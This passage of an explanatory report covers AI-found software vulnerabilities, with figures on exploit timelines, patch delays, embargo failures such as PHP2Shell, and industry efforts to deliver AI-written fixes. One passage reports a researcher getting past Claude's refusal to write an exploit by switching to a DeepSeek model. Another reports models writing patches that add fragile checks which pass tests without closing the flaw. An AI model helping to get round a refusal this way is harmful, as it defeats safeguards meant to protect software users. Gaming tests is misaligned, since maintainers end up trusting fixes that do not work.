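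Another rule is that reporters must treat bugs found with AI as public from the start, because several researchers often find the same bug within a day and an attacker may be among them. Reporters post the fix openly, without explaining how to exploit the bug, and privately send maintainers the code that triggers the bug. Posting the fix openly also lets the project's automatic tests and reviewers check it straight away, which doesn't happen at first with a private fix.

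The flood of AI-prompted Linux patches may be easing too. In November, Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reported Torvalds's remark that the worst might be over. That would make sense if the models have already found most of the flaws they can, but a stronger model could start the flood again.

### Firefox

Mozilla, which employs a security team for Firefox, had a very different experience from most other open-source projects. In the first campaign, early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 Firefox files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla the 112 reports mentioned earlier. Of these, 22 described vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 as high severity.

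Ben Asher and colleagues at first checked each crash by hand, but Mozilla's researchers told them to send everything in bulk, even crashes they weren't sure had security implications. Of the 112 reports, 90 turned out not to be vulnerabilities, which might have been a burden for a volunteer maintainer. Mozilla fixed most of the problems in the next version, Firefox 148, and planned to fix the rest soon afterwards.

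The numbers rose sharply with Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, included fixes for 271 bugs that the model had identified. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that 180 of these were high severity, meaning that an attacker might exploit them when a user visited a malicious web page. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total that month, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April as in the previous two* notes that this was about as many as in the previous two years.

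Mozilla fixed about 14 security bugs a day in one program, while the maintainers of Anthropic's 680 projects together fixed about three a day. The comparison is a little unfair. Mozilla released the fixes in April but must have written some of them earlier, and its total includes bugs that didn't come from Mythos Preview. Those maintainers also fixed flaws from other sources, which Anthropic doesn't count.

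Mozilla had other advantages besides its staff. It ran the model on its own code and, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), had worked out its own way of using the models. According to Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April*, this included ways to filter out false alarms before they reached the developers. The people who found the bugs, decided which ones mattered and approved the fixes all worked for Mozilla. Even so, Mozilla says keeping up took long days over several months.

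Better checking before a report goes out may help projects that have no such team. Cornelißen runs his own small AI-assisted search and has reported 120 findings from it to 15 projects, whose maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is eight reports per project, about the same as Anthropic's average of 7.5, but maintainers fixed a far higher share. He credits the difference to checking every finding and attaching proof before a maintainer sees it. He has an interest in saying so, and he doesn't give the age or severity of his findings, either of which could explain much of the gap.

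## From merged patch to protected machine

Users are still vulnerable after the maintainer of the calendar library merges the one-line fix. The fix has to go through a new release, sometimes a backport, and an update to each calendar program before they can install it.

The library's code is public, so attackers can start studying the fix on Monday, before it protects users. The new line checks the length of an event's title, which shows them where the flaw was and roughly what kind of file would trigger it.

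A company that keeps its source code private, such as Microsoft, has a smaller problem. Outsiders first see the fix when the update comes out, so users can install it as soon as attackers can study it. Attackers then have to compare two versions of a compiled program, which is much harder to read than source code.

This used to be slow work for specialists. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, published by Anthropic in June 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. The paper measures how much faster language models can do it.

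### Anthropic's N-day study

The team gave six Claude models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each patch, the model received the changed lines, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. A successful exploit had to read a secret file that the engine should keep out of reach, and fail on the fixed copy. Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically and the user only has to restart it.

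A second test used 21 flaws in the core of Windows. All of them could allow privilege escalation, in which someone with a limited account takes full control of the machine. The models had the compiled program from before and after the patch, some standard analysis of it, and Microsoft's public notice, but no source code. An attacker would have the same material on the day of the update.

| Claude Mythos Preview | Firefox | Windows |
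|---|---|---|
| Patches studied | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Time until the last exploit | About 12 hours | About 6 hours |
| Defenders' time | 19 days (median) from public fix to release | About 7 days from release to 90% of devices |

The defenders' times cover different parts of the patch gap. Firefox's 19 days come before the release, when ordinary users have nothing to install. Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, when the release would still have been 18 days away. Windows users can install a fix on the day it comes out, but many companies spread installation over several days. Xiao and colleagues took their figure from Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates companies' machines in stages and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

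The attacker's times are a little optimistic because they come from the fastest of three attempts at each flaw and seem to hold only if the attacker works on every flaw at once. But separate agents can easily work in parallel, and the eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best publicly available model in the study, wrote two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows exploit, even with Anthropic's safeguards switched off. So in June, the ability to write such exploits depended heavily on a model that few people could use, though stronger models have come out since.

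Both tests left out parts of a real attack. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine on its own, so the exploits didn't have to get past the rest of the browser's defenses. The Windows exploits would help only someone who already had access to the machine. The models didn't have to find victims, deliver the exploit or avoid detection. Every patch in the tests was also already known to fix a security flaw, whereas someone watching Firefox's public code would have to pick out the security fixes from many ordinary changes.

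The study therefore compares working exploits with installed fixes, even though an attacker with a working exploit still has steps left, and this makes defenders look slower than they are. Nobody knows how long those steps would take. Still, Xiao and colleagues say that exploit writing used to be the step most limited by scarce expertise, and an attacker who has a working exploit after 12 hours has plenty of time for the other steps before a release 19 days away.

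By June, Mozilla had moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If a fix is equally likely to be ready on any day, this cuts the average wait for the next release from about 15 days to three and a half, which is still seven times as long as Mythos Preview needed for all eight exploits.

The Windows results also raise doubts about how companies decide which patches to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. Most of these results don't contradict the ratings, because a crash isn't an exploit. But the model gained full control through one flaw that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely."

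Many machines take far longer to update than the ones in these comparisons. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Owners of medical devices and industrial equipment may have to wait for a planned shutdown, or for the manufacturer to approve the fix. Releasing patches sooner does little to shorten the time these machines are in danger, which grows as attackers develop exploits faster.

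### Fixes that miss the release

Some merged fixes never reach users. Roi Nisimi, the Orca Security researcher whom Bressers interviewed about missing backports, calls these cases backport gaps.

Nisimi says the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Their notes on the change often cited an official security advisory, which is how he found the most serious cases. An attacker could search the same public notes.

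He attributes most of the gaps to how projects organize their work. Backporting is largely manual because only the maintainers know which old versions they still support, and small teams tend to spend their time on new features. Some projects have a label that should start an automatic backport, but nobody applies it, or the automation doesn't work properly.

Nisimi now scans for backport gaps automatically and says his results are "in the thousands." The figure comes from a conversation, and many of the gaps may be minor, but he also describes serious vulnerabilities in popular projects. The original fixes were merged, so a study of merge rates would count each one as a success.

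Even a machine's owner may find it hard to tell whether a fix has been installed. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) gives the example of a web server running Ubuntu. PHP's developers fixed two critical flaws in version 8.3.36, but a fully patched Ubuntu server still reports version 8.3.6, because Ubuntu adapts the fix to the older version and keeps the old number. An owner who checks only the number would think the server was still vulnerable.

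### Embargoes

Maintainers try to reduce the attackers' head start with an embargo, the period of secrecy in a coordinated disclosure. This is difficult for open-source projects, since they normally work in public. In May 2026, an embargo on a Linux kernel flaw broke after a researcher noticed the fix in the public code and published what he had found. Others had spotted it before him, according to *vulnerability embargos are dead* (jericho, 2026). He gave the flaw a new name, so for a short time people could easily mistake it for a second flaw.

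Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, argues that AI agents weaken embargoes. In August he described what happened when OCaml developers shared a security patch for discussion. Such discussions usually take a few days, and a release within a week or two is reasonable. But within about ten minutes, a website received suspicious requests that matched the type of flaw (Willison, 2026).

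Madhavapeddy then tried it himself and found that his agents could work out the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Claude refused the task, so he used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One company's safeguards therefore do little to stop someone who can switch to another model.

The ten-minute figure comes from a single observation, and a suspicious request is only an attempt. Automated scanners test websites for common flaws all the time, so some of the requests may have arrived then by coincidence. Madhavapeddy's experiment is better evidence, though he is an expert on the code and may have given his agents a better hint than an outsider could.

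Stanley (2026) had been more skeptical on a security mailing list in April. Stanley argued that people can find any flaw with enough time and money, but public AI services are slow and expensive, so one person finding a flaw with a language model doesn't mean that anyone else can trivially find it too. This doesn't really conflict with Madhavapeddy's result, because his agents knew roughly what to look for, and such a hint can save most of the time and money. Stanley also tells colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful about using public AI services to write fixes for secret flaws.

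According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy's proposals include developing fixes in private, releasing new versions continuously, and having the companies that carry web traffic block attacks until site owners update. But private work leaves out most of a project's usual reviewers, and continuous releases give everybody less time to test.

Delays can also come from outside the project. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from online storage. Willison reports that Craig-Wood received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month this summer. Getting a CVE catalog number used to take two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so Craig-Wood publishes fixes without one. A company that relies on CVE numbers to decide what to update could learn about a fix weeks after attackers were able to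 read it.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 an embargo failed on a much larger scale. PHP2Shell is a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a language used by roughly 70% of websites. They could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. The security company Wiz found the first flaw with the help of models from Google and OpenAI, and Willison (2026) reproduces its timeline. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) add the dates of early attacks.

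| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 19 | Wiz finds the first flaw |
| August 20–21 | Wiz confirms that it can take over sites built with Drupal and WordPress |
| August 24 | Wiz reports the flaws to PHP |
| September 21 | PHP acknowledges the reports and begins a coordinated fix |
| October 17 | Date of an attempted attack that Amazon later identified |
| October 20 | First attempt on OffSeq's decoy servers, about 16 hours before the patch |
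| October 21 | PHP releases the fixes |

Wiz had a working exploit one day after finding the flaw, while the fix came 58 days after the report. This is a single case, but few others allow such a direct comparison of exploiting and patching the same flaw. PHP took 28 of the 58 days to acknowledge the report, and the other 30 went into coordinating the release as well as programming, so the total doesn't measure how hard the patch was to write.

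Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that word of the flaws got out before the patch was ready, and that several security companies had seen attempted attacks by then. Some owners took their websites offline. Others tried changing PHP's settings, but Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP core developer, said only an update would solve the problem.

Updating was harder for people running older versions of PHP. The flaws went back to version 5.4. PHP released fixes for the four newest series, and OffSeq lists backports for three older ones. Anyone still running a version from 5.4 to 7.3 had to upgrade to a series with a fix, unless their supplier had made its own backport.

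The feared mass break-ins hadn't happened by October 26, five days after the patch. By then, decoy servers and other sensors run by a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. But there were no public reports of a successful attack on a real organization. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm it.

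Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity did record attackers taking over unpatched decoy servers 35 times, but he had set up the servers to make the attack easier. The security company Trail of Bits had an unreleased exploit that its chief executive said worked reliably on servers with ordinary settings. If so, a skilled team could produce something close to an operational exploit within days, but there was no sign that criminals had one.

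Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs distinguished between many attempts, an exploit that works on a particular server, and a mass attack that works on many different servers. By October 26 only the first two had happened. This fits the earlier evidence that models are worse at succeeding reliably than at succeeding once. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said the whole industry had been spending its token budgets on PHP2Shell for nearly a week without producing a wave of indiscriminate break-ins.

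Quick patching may have helped too, though nobody has separated its effect from that of the attack's difficulty. Five days is also a short time, and victims may take months to discover or report a break-in. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The absence of a disaster doesn't settle the question, because the emergency response may have helped prevent one.

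### Patches that break systems

Companies have good reasons not to install every patch immediately. Security teams often have to test patches first to avoid crashes, and many fixes require downtime, as Axios reports in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. Microsoft's July update fixed 622 flaws, a record at the time.

In November 2026, a rush to patch software seemed to cause a series of outages. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, reports that Senator Mark Warner blamed the rush. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, also took the outages as a sign that the rush was breaking things. The engineer Lorin Hochstein collected the published explanations for nine of the outages.

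| Organization | Date | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | November 12 | Microsoft's preliminary report, with no reported link to a security patch |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | November 13 | New equipment overloaded an older network |
| Workday | November 13 | Backup systems wrote to live databases |
| Anthropic | November 13 | No details |
| United Airlines | November 16 | No details |
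| JPMorgan Chase | November 16 | A software bug |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | November 17 | Patches for the PHP flaws |
| Apple | November 17 | An internal update |
| Marriott | November 17 | No details |

In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) found that work on vulnerabilities was explicitly reported in only one of the nine cases, the NSA's. The FAA's problem came from work to replace old copper wires with fiber-optic cables. Apple's update and JPMorgan's bug might have been related to a security fix, but neither company has said so.

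Officials' explanations were often vaguer than the headlines. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told lawmakers that the outages were separate and "associated with maintenance and technical changes," which covers much more than security patches, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained that nobody had fully explained them. The research chief of Downdetector, a service that tracks outages, thought the cluster was partly a coincidence and saw outages trending downward.

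The evidence is better for the NSA. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) describes three days of problems on the agency's classified internal network. Clayton said in a television interview that some systems hadn't come back up as expected after the PHP patches. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that several other sources gave the same cause.

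*DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026) reports that the NSA's own statement mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance." The connection to PHP therefore depends on Clayton and unnamed sources, not on a published investigation. It is also unclear whether the agency was rushing. Its network failed 27 days after PHP released the fixes, though an organization of that size may still have been installing them.

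One probable case in nine isn't enough to blame hurried patches for the November outages, but such patches can cause outages, and companies have to weigh that risk against the risk of an attack. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage that would cost a company $1 million, and a week of testing would reveal the problem. Testing then saves $10,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $5 million, waiting a week makes sense only if it raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.2 percentage points.

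Faster exploits make that limit easier to exceed, especially for a public web server that anyone can attack. A classified internal network is much harder for outsiders to reach, so its owner can usually take longer to test.

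## Attempts to deliver fixes along with reports

In November 2026, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known fix. Several companies and foundations now try to do more of the repair themselves by sending maintainers a patch, or at least solid evidence, with each report. How much this helps depends on which part of the maintainer's work it replaces.

### What each attachment saves

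A maintainer can confirm a report much faster if it includes a proof of concept they can run, often called a reproducer. With the researcher's file, the calendar library's maintainer can see the crash within minutes instead of tracing old code for hours. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, says a report with a real exploit is "basically job done for an engineer" because the engineer can verify it immediately.

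But a proof of concept can't show whether the behavior should count as a vulnerability. Suppose a backup program runs whatever commands its owner puts in a settings file. A model can easily show that an altered settings file runs commands, but if only the owner can alter the file, nobody has gained an ability they weren't supposed to have. The maintainer has to know who is supposed to control that file, and that may not be in the documentation.

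A regression test included with a patch lets the maintainer check the patch quickly and saves the project from writing one later. The maintainer still has to judge whether the test covers the cause of the bug or only the file the researcher supplied.

For a small flaw, a proposed patch may save the maintainer less time than a good proof of concept. Suppose the maintainer of a calendar library needs four hours to confirm a report, one hour to write the patch, and three hours to test, release and backport it. A good proof of concept might cut the four hours to one. Even a perfect patch would save only the hour of writing, minus the time the maintainer spends reading it.

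A patch would save maintainers more time on a difficult flaw, but models are less reliable at fixing difficult flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex vulnerabilities. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the ways to exploit the flaw, or added a fragile check that passed the tests.

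The team concluded that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide a problem than to fix one. That is probably too pessimistic for ordinary flaws, since the six flaws were unusually hard and some runs gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. Still, the conclusion suggests that someone who knows the code should review a difficult patch, whoever sends it.

### CodeMender

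Google DeepMind's CodeMender is an agent that writes security patches. In October 2025, its developers said they had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, some to projects as large as 4.5 million lines of code (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Particle News' *DeepMind introduces CodeMender, an autonomous agent to fix software vulnerabilities* reports that human researchers were reviewing every patch. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that projects had accepted "many" of the patches it submitted, which is too vague to give an acceptance rate.

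In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for fuzzing open-source programs. Kilian and Ingram (2026) describe the combination in *From Finding to Fixing*. OSS-Fuzz finds a flaw by making a program crash, so it rarely reports a false alarm and always has an input that triggers the flaw. CodeMender gets the crash details and the code, explores several possible causes in parallel, and writes a patch. Maintainers of C and C++ projects that use OSS-Fuzz now receive these patches with eligible reports of memory errors, unless they opt out. Google sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code.

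Before a maintainer sees a patch, Google checks that the program compiles, the crash has stopped and the functionality tests still pass. In the studies described earlier, between a third and almost half of the patches that passed such checks failed a stricter check. CodeMender has other safeguards, such as comparing the program's behavior before and after the change, but nobody has published a similar test of its patches.

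Google's engineers also review the patches themselves, but only during the beta. If Google ends this review before the automatic checks get much better, maintainers will have to catch the bad patches themselves. The July announcement doesn't update the figure of 72, so it doesn't show how many patches maintainers have merged since the change.

### AISLE and OpenSSL

The security company AISLE has focused much of its public work on OpenSSL, the encryption library. Its results are easier to check than most because OpenSSL publishes the names of the people who found and fixed each vulnerability.

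In August 2025, AISLE's system found three flaws in OpenSSL within about a week. AISLE says that OpenSSL used its proposed fixes for all three. The project still had a lot of work to do, since the fixes had to cover seven versions of the library. It released them on September 30, more than six weeks after the last discovery.

OpenSSL's January 2026 release fixed 12 vulnerabilities, and AISLE says it found them all. AISLE wrote five of the 12 fixes, according to a summary of Fort's *AISLE Discovered 12 out of 12 OpenSSL Vulnerabilities* (2026). Across both releases, OpenSSL used AISLE's fixes for eight of 15 flaws. OpenSSL didn't necessarily reject patches for the other seven, because AISLE may not have proposed one for each, or the maintainers may have preferred to write their own.

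OpenSSL's records in some cases credit different people with finding a flaw and fixing it. For one of the January flaws, *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits two AISLE researchers and someone from another company with the discovery, and Tomáš Mráz with the fix. For a flaw from April, *Vulnerabilities 3.4* credits an AISLE researcher with the discovery and two other people with the fix.

AISLE also caught six flaws in code that OpenSSL hadn't released yet. These take the least work to fix, since no user has to install an update and no older version needs a backport.

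### Filtering before the maintainer sees anything

OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June 2026. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a service in which security engineers review a model's findings before they reach maintainers, then work with each project on patches and tests. The first round covered 19 projects, including curl and Python. It found hundreds of bugs and led to 64 pull requests and 51 written reports, according to thenote.app's *Introducing Patch the Planet*, a summary of the launch post.

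The projects had merged 37 changes by the launch, with many others still under review. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that the merged changes include new tests, scanning tools and features that maintainers had long wanted. Fewer than 37 vulnerabilities must therefore have been fixed, but these additions may be worth more to a project than another security patch.

GitHub and Microsoft filtered much more heavily in a pilot of a system called MDASH. Some of its agents look for flaws, others debate whether each flaw is real, and a third group tries to prove it with a working attack. The pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the filter removed at least 95% of them. The projects still received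 an average of 16.5 reports each, which is a lot for a small team, and a filter that strict may have discarded some real flaws.

Athena, a coalition led by the software company Chainguard, removes duplicate reports and sends the rest to maintainers in batches. By late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). It also plans to build hardened versions of the affected projects before the flaws become public. Users of those versions could get a fix before the original project merges it, but everyone else would have to wait for the merge.

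These efforts publish different kinds of numbers, and a fix counts for most users only once a maintainer has accepted it.

| Effort | Who checks before the maintainer | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| CodeMender | Automatic tests and Google staff | 72 fixes contributed by October 2025 |
| AISLE | AISLE | 8 fixes used in two OpenSSL releases |
| Patch the Planet | Security engineers | 37 changes merged by June 2026, not all of them security fixes |
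| MDASH pilot | GitHub and Microsoft | 99 reports delivered |
| Athena | The coalition | More than 2,000 patches developed by June 2026 |

The first three rows total 117 contributions over more than a year. Mozilla's own developers fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month. The outside efforts have probably grown since these counts, but so far the public record contains far more evidence of companies writing patches than of maintainers merging them.

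### OSS Scanner

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which opened to open-source projects on October 8, 2026, sends them reports directly from its strongest models, without manual validation. Anthropic dropped that check because its models produce findings faster than it can validate them by hand, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service is free, and projects have to apply for it.

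Maintainers receive a bundle of reports by email. Each report explains a suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and some include a fix. Maintainers can specify which inputs the scanner should treat as hostile, how it should rate severity, and what sort of patches they want. This could prevent some misunderstandings that a proof of concept can't resolve. Unvalidated reports have no 90-day deadline, although one may start if Anthropic later validates the finding.

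Critics object that the service moves the checking to the maintainers. Cornelißen (2026) argues in *OSS Scanner* that the service solves a problem for Anthropic, and that whether it also solves one for maintainers depends on how much time they have. VulnCheck makes the same complaint and points to the many reports that curl's maintainers decided were not vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's own trial had much better results. Professional testers assessed 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical, in 48 projects. They found that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong. At curl, only five of 45 reports described vulnerabilities. The two results are compatible because nearly all of curl's reports were rated low, where it is hardest to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Curl also judged the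 reports by its own criteria rather than Anthropic's.

The service does move work to the projects, as critics say, but the projects have agreed to take it on and can pause the reports or leave. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That excludes most of the projects that need help. Those projects might benefit indirectly if human reviewers spend less time on the enrolled projects and more on them.

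Even established projects may struggle to keep up with security reports. OpenSSL's security inbox used to get about nine reports and inquiries a month and now gets about 70, as Poireault (2026) reports in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

### Akrites and the objection from maintainers

The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, announced a coalition called Akrites in June 2026. Its founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the banks Citi and JPMorganChase. The coalition plans to have a shared team collect reports, remove duplicates, confirm the flaws, prepare fixes and coordinate their release. The Linux Foundation (2026) says fixes will go back to each project "on maintainers' terms."

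Francis Perron, who runs the Akrites response team, said in August that the team will by default have a patch ready before it discloses a flaw, and will try to involve maintainers early in writing the patch (Perron, 2026). By then Akrites had received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that each member must contribute one to ten engineers as well as a fee.

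Akrites has more than 20 founding members, and so at least 20 engineers. If a report takes two to eight hours to check, as in the estimate quoted earlier, 20 people working full time could check 1,000 reports in roughly three to ten weeks. Akrites can probably handle the checking, but it will have more trouble finding people who know each project well enough to judge a fix.

Jeremy Stanley, who handles security reports for several open-source communities, raised this problem on the oss-security mailing list in July. Stanley (2026) wrote that most bug reports used to come from users who had run into a problem with the software. Most now come from researchers who don't use it and have little idea how it is meant to work. The bugs are usually real, but few would be of practical use to an attacker.

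The people who can judge such reports are already busy with other work. Stanley therefore doesn't want "an outside consultant telling us what to fix and how." He would rather have more contributors take over routine maintenance, most of which has nothing to do with security, so that experienced members have time to evaluate vulnerabilities.

This is a good argument for projects with an active team. A newcomer can update documentation or repair a broken test within days, but may need years to learn the reasons behind a project's design choices. Outside engineers who start with security patches are taking on the work that requires the most knowledge. The argument is weaker for a project that has nobody left to free up, and many widely used libraries depend on one or two people.

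A harsher complaint about Akrites, quoted in the same discussion, accused the Linux Foundation of planning to take over projects instead of giving maintainers the financial support they had lacked for 20 years. The foundation announced a narrower role for Akrites, as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages with no active maintainer. Much will depend on who decides that a maintainer is inactive, since a volunteer who takes two months to answer might seem inactive to a bank that urgently needs a flaw fixed.

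### Money for maintainers

Companies have also started giving more money. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon, GitHub, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI committed $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund for open-source security (Lagonsin, 2026, *GitHub backs Alpha-Omega with fresh open source funds*). Alpha-Omega is providing the initial funding for Akrites.

In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching, and develop designs that prevent whole classes of attack. The money comes as credits, according to The Next Web (2026). Model credits can pay for more candidate patches, but not for maintainers' living expenses.

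GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* describes a fund that offers $10,000 directly to each selected project, along with $100,000 in cloud credits and three weeks of security training. If a maintainer's time costs $100 an hour, $10,000 pays for 100 hours, enough to check between 12 and 50 reports. Curl received 45 reports in one email from Anthropic. A single grant can help a project through a bad month, but it doesn't create a job, and Stanley's routine maintenance is ongoing.

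### Software that needs fewer patches

Projects can also prevent flaws instead of patching them one at a time. The calendar library's flaw is a kind of memory error that C and C++ allow. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Java and Go, prevent nearly all such errors in ordinary code. In Rust, the same false length would produce an error or stop the program, so an attacker might still be able to crash a calendar program but couldn't use that flaw to run commands on the machine.

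Unlike a patch, the protection covers flaws that nobody has found yet, but it doesn't cover mistakes in a program's logic. For example, the flaw in Lunary that let one customer delete another's project came from a missing permission check, a mistake a programmer can make in any language.

Rewriting an existing program takes a lot of work. For the maintainer, the rewrite is one enormous patch that has to meet every requirement a small one does. The new calendar library would have to accept the same odd files as the old one, including those from the popular program that overstates the length of titles by one character. The maintainer would have to learn the new language well enough to review the code, and would probably have to keep fixing the C version for years while users moved over.

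Models could do much of the translation, and automatic checks work better for it than for most patches. An agent can run millions of ordinary files through both versions and compare the results, because the old library's output shows what the new version should produce. The comparison is less useful for malicious files, where the old behavior may be what needs to change. Somebody also has to understand and maintain the new version.

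An easier policy is to leave the old code alone and write only new code in a memory-safe language. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, mainly because its developers had adopted this policy. It works well when most flaws are in recent code, since people find and fix the older ones over time. But models are now finding flaws that people missed for decades. One of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE reported in January was in code from 1998.

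Old C code can get some of the same protection without a rewrite. Programmers can add annotations that give the compiler the size of each buffer, and the compiler inserts the missing bounds checks. DeepMind used CodeMender to annotate parts of the image library libwebp, and says the annotations would have blocked an exploit for a serious flaw found in 2023. The maintainers can keep working in C, but they have to review the annotations and keep them correct as the code changes.

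## Costs and capacity of attackers and defenders

Money for security work does the most good at the step that costs the most. Pesoli and colleagues divide the work into stages and give a formula for the cost of each accepted fix. In simpler letters than theirs, it is:

cost per accepted fix = (*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) ÷ (*N* × *s*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *G* | Cost of generating candidate reports, including model fees and the computing needed to build and run the software |
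| *V* | Cost of validating the reports by reproducing each one and removing duplicates |
| *R* | Cost of preparing repairs, including patches, tests and an explanation for the reviewer |
| *T* | Cost of the maintainer's triage, which here includes setting priorities, review and release |
| *N* | Number of candidate reports |
| *s* | Share of the reports that turn out to describe vulnerabilities |

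The number of confirmed vulnerabilities is *N* × *s*. Pesoli and colleagues list the cost of proving that a flaw is exploitable as a separate item, because maintainers don't always need that proof.

Somebody has to check every report, but only confirmed vulnerabilities need a repair and a release. If one report in five describes a vulnerability, each fix requires checking five reports on average.

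Dividing by the number of confirmed vulnerabilities gives the cost per fix only if all of them are fixed. If maintainers merged fixes for half of them, each fix would cost up to twice what the formula gives.

### A worked example from Firefox

In Anthropic's first Firefox campaign, 22 of 112 reports (*s* = 19.6%) described vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert needs half an hour to two hours to check a report and costs $100 to $250 an hour. Checking all 112 reports would cost between $5,600 (112 × 0.5 × $100) and $56,000 (112 × 2 × $250), or $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 vulnerabilities. Anthropic didn't publish what it spent on the model, so Pesoli and colleagues try a range of $5,000 to $20,000.

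They give no figures for repair or triage. Nobody has published the real hours for Firefox, so the hours used here are assumptions: one to eight for preparing a patch and its tests, and another three to eight for the maintainer's review, release and backports, at the same hourly rates.

| Stage | Basis | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating reports | Assumed total of $5,000–$20,000 | $227 | $909 |
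| Validating reports | 112 reports, assumed 0.5–2 hours each | $255 | $2,545 |
| Preparing the repair | Assumed 1–8 hours per vulnerability | $100 | $2,000 |
| Maintainer's triage, review and release | Assumed 3–8 hours per vulnerability | $300 | $2,000 |
| Total per fix | | $882 | $7,454 |

People's time makes up 74% of the low total and 88% of the high one, so even a free model would reduce the cost of a fix by only 12% to 26%. Doubling the share of reports that describe vulnerabilities would save about a quarter of the cost at either end of the range, because each fix would require half as much searching and checking.

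The total doesn't show how much of the work falls on volunteers, so Pesoli and colleagues suggest measuring accepted fixes per maintainer-hour for open-source projects. The maintainers in this example would spend 5.5 to 18 hours on each fix if they did the checking as well as the review and release, but only 3 to 8 hours if the finder did the checking. Good checking by the finder would therefore roughly double the number of fixes the same maintainers could release.

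Real costs may be higher than those reported for the published campaigns. Pesoli and colleagues point out that organizations have good reasons to publish successful searches but few to publish failed ones.

### Exploit costs and exploit prices

The total of $882 to $7,454 per fix and the $2,000 or so that each crude Firefox exploit cost in Anthropic's experiment cover different work. The exploit figure includes only computing, and the exploits worked only in a browser without some of its defenses. The fix figure also includes experts' time, and the work ends with a release that users can install. A fair comparison would add what an attacker spends on reaching victims, getting past the remaining defenses and staying hidden, which none of these experiments measured.

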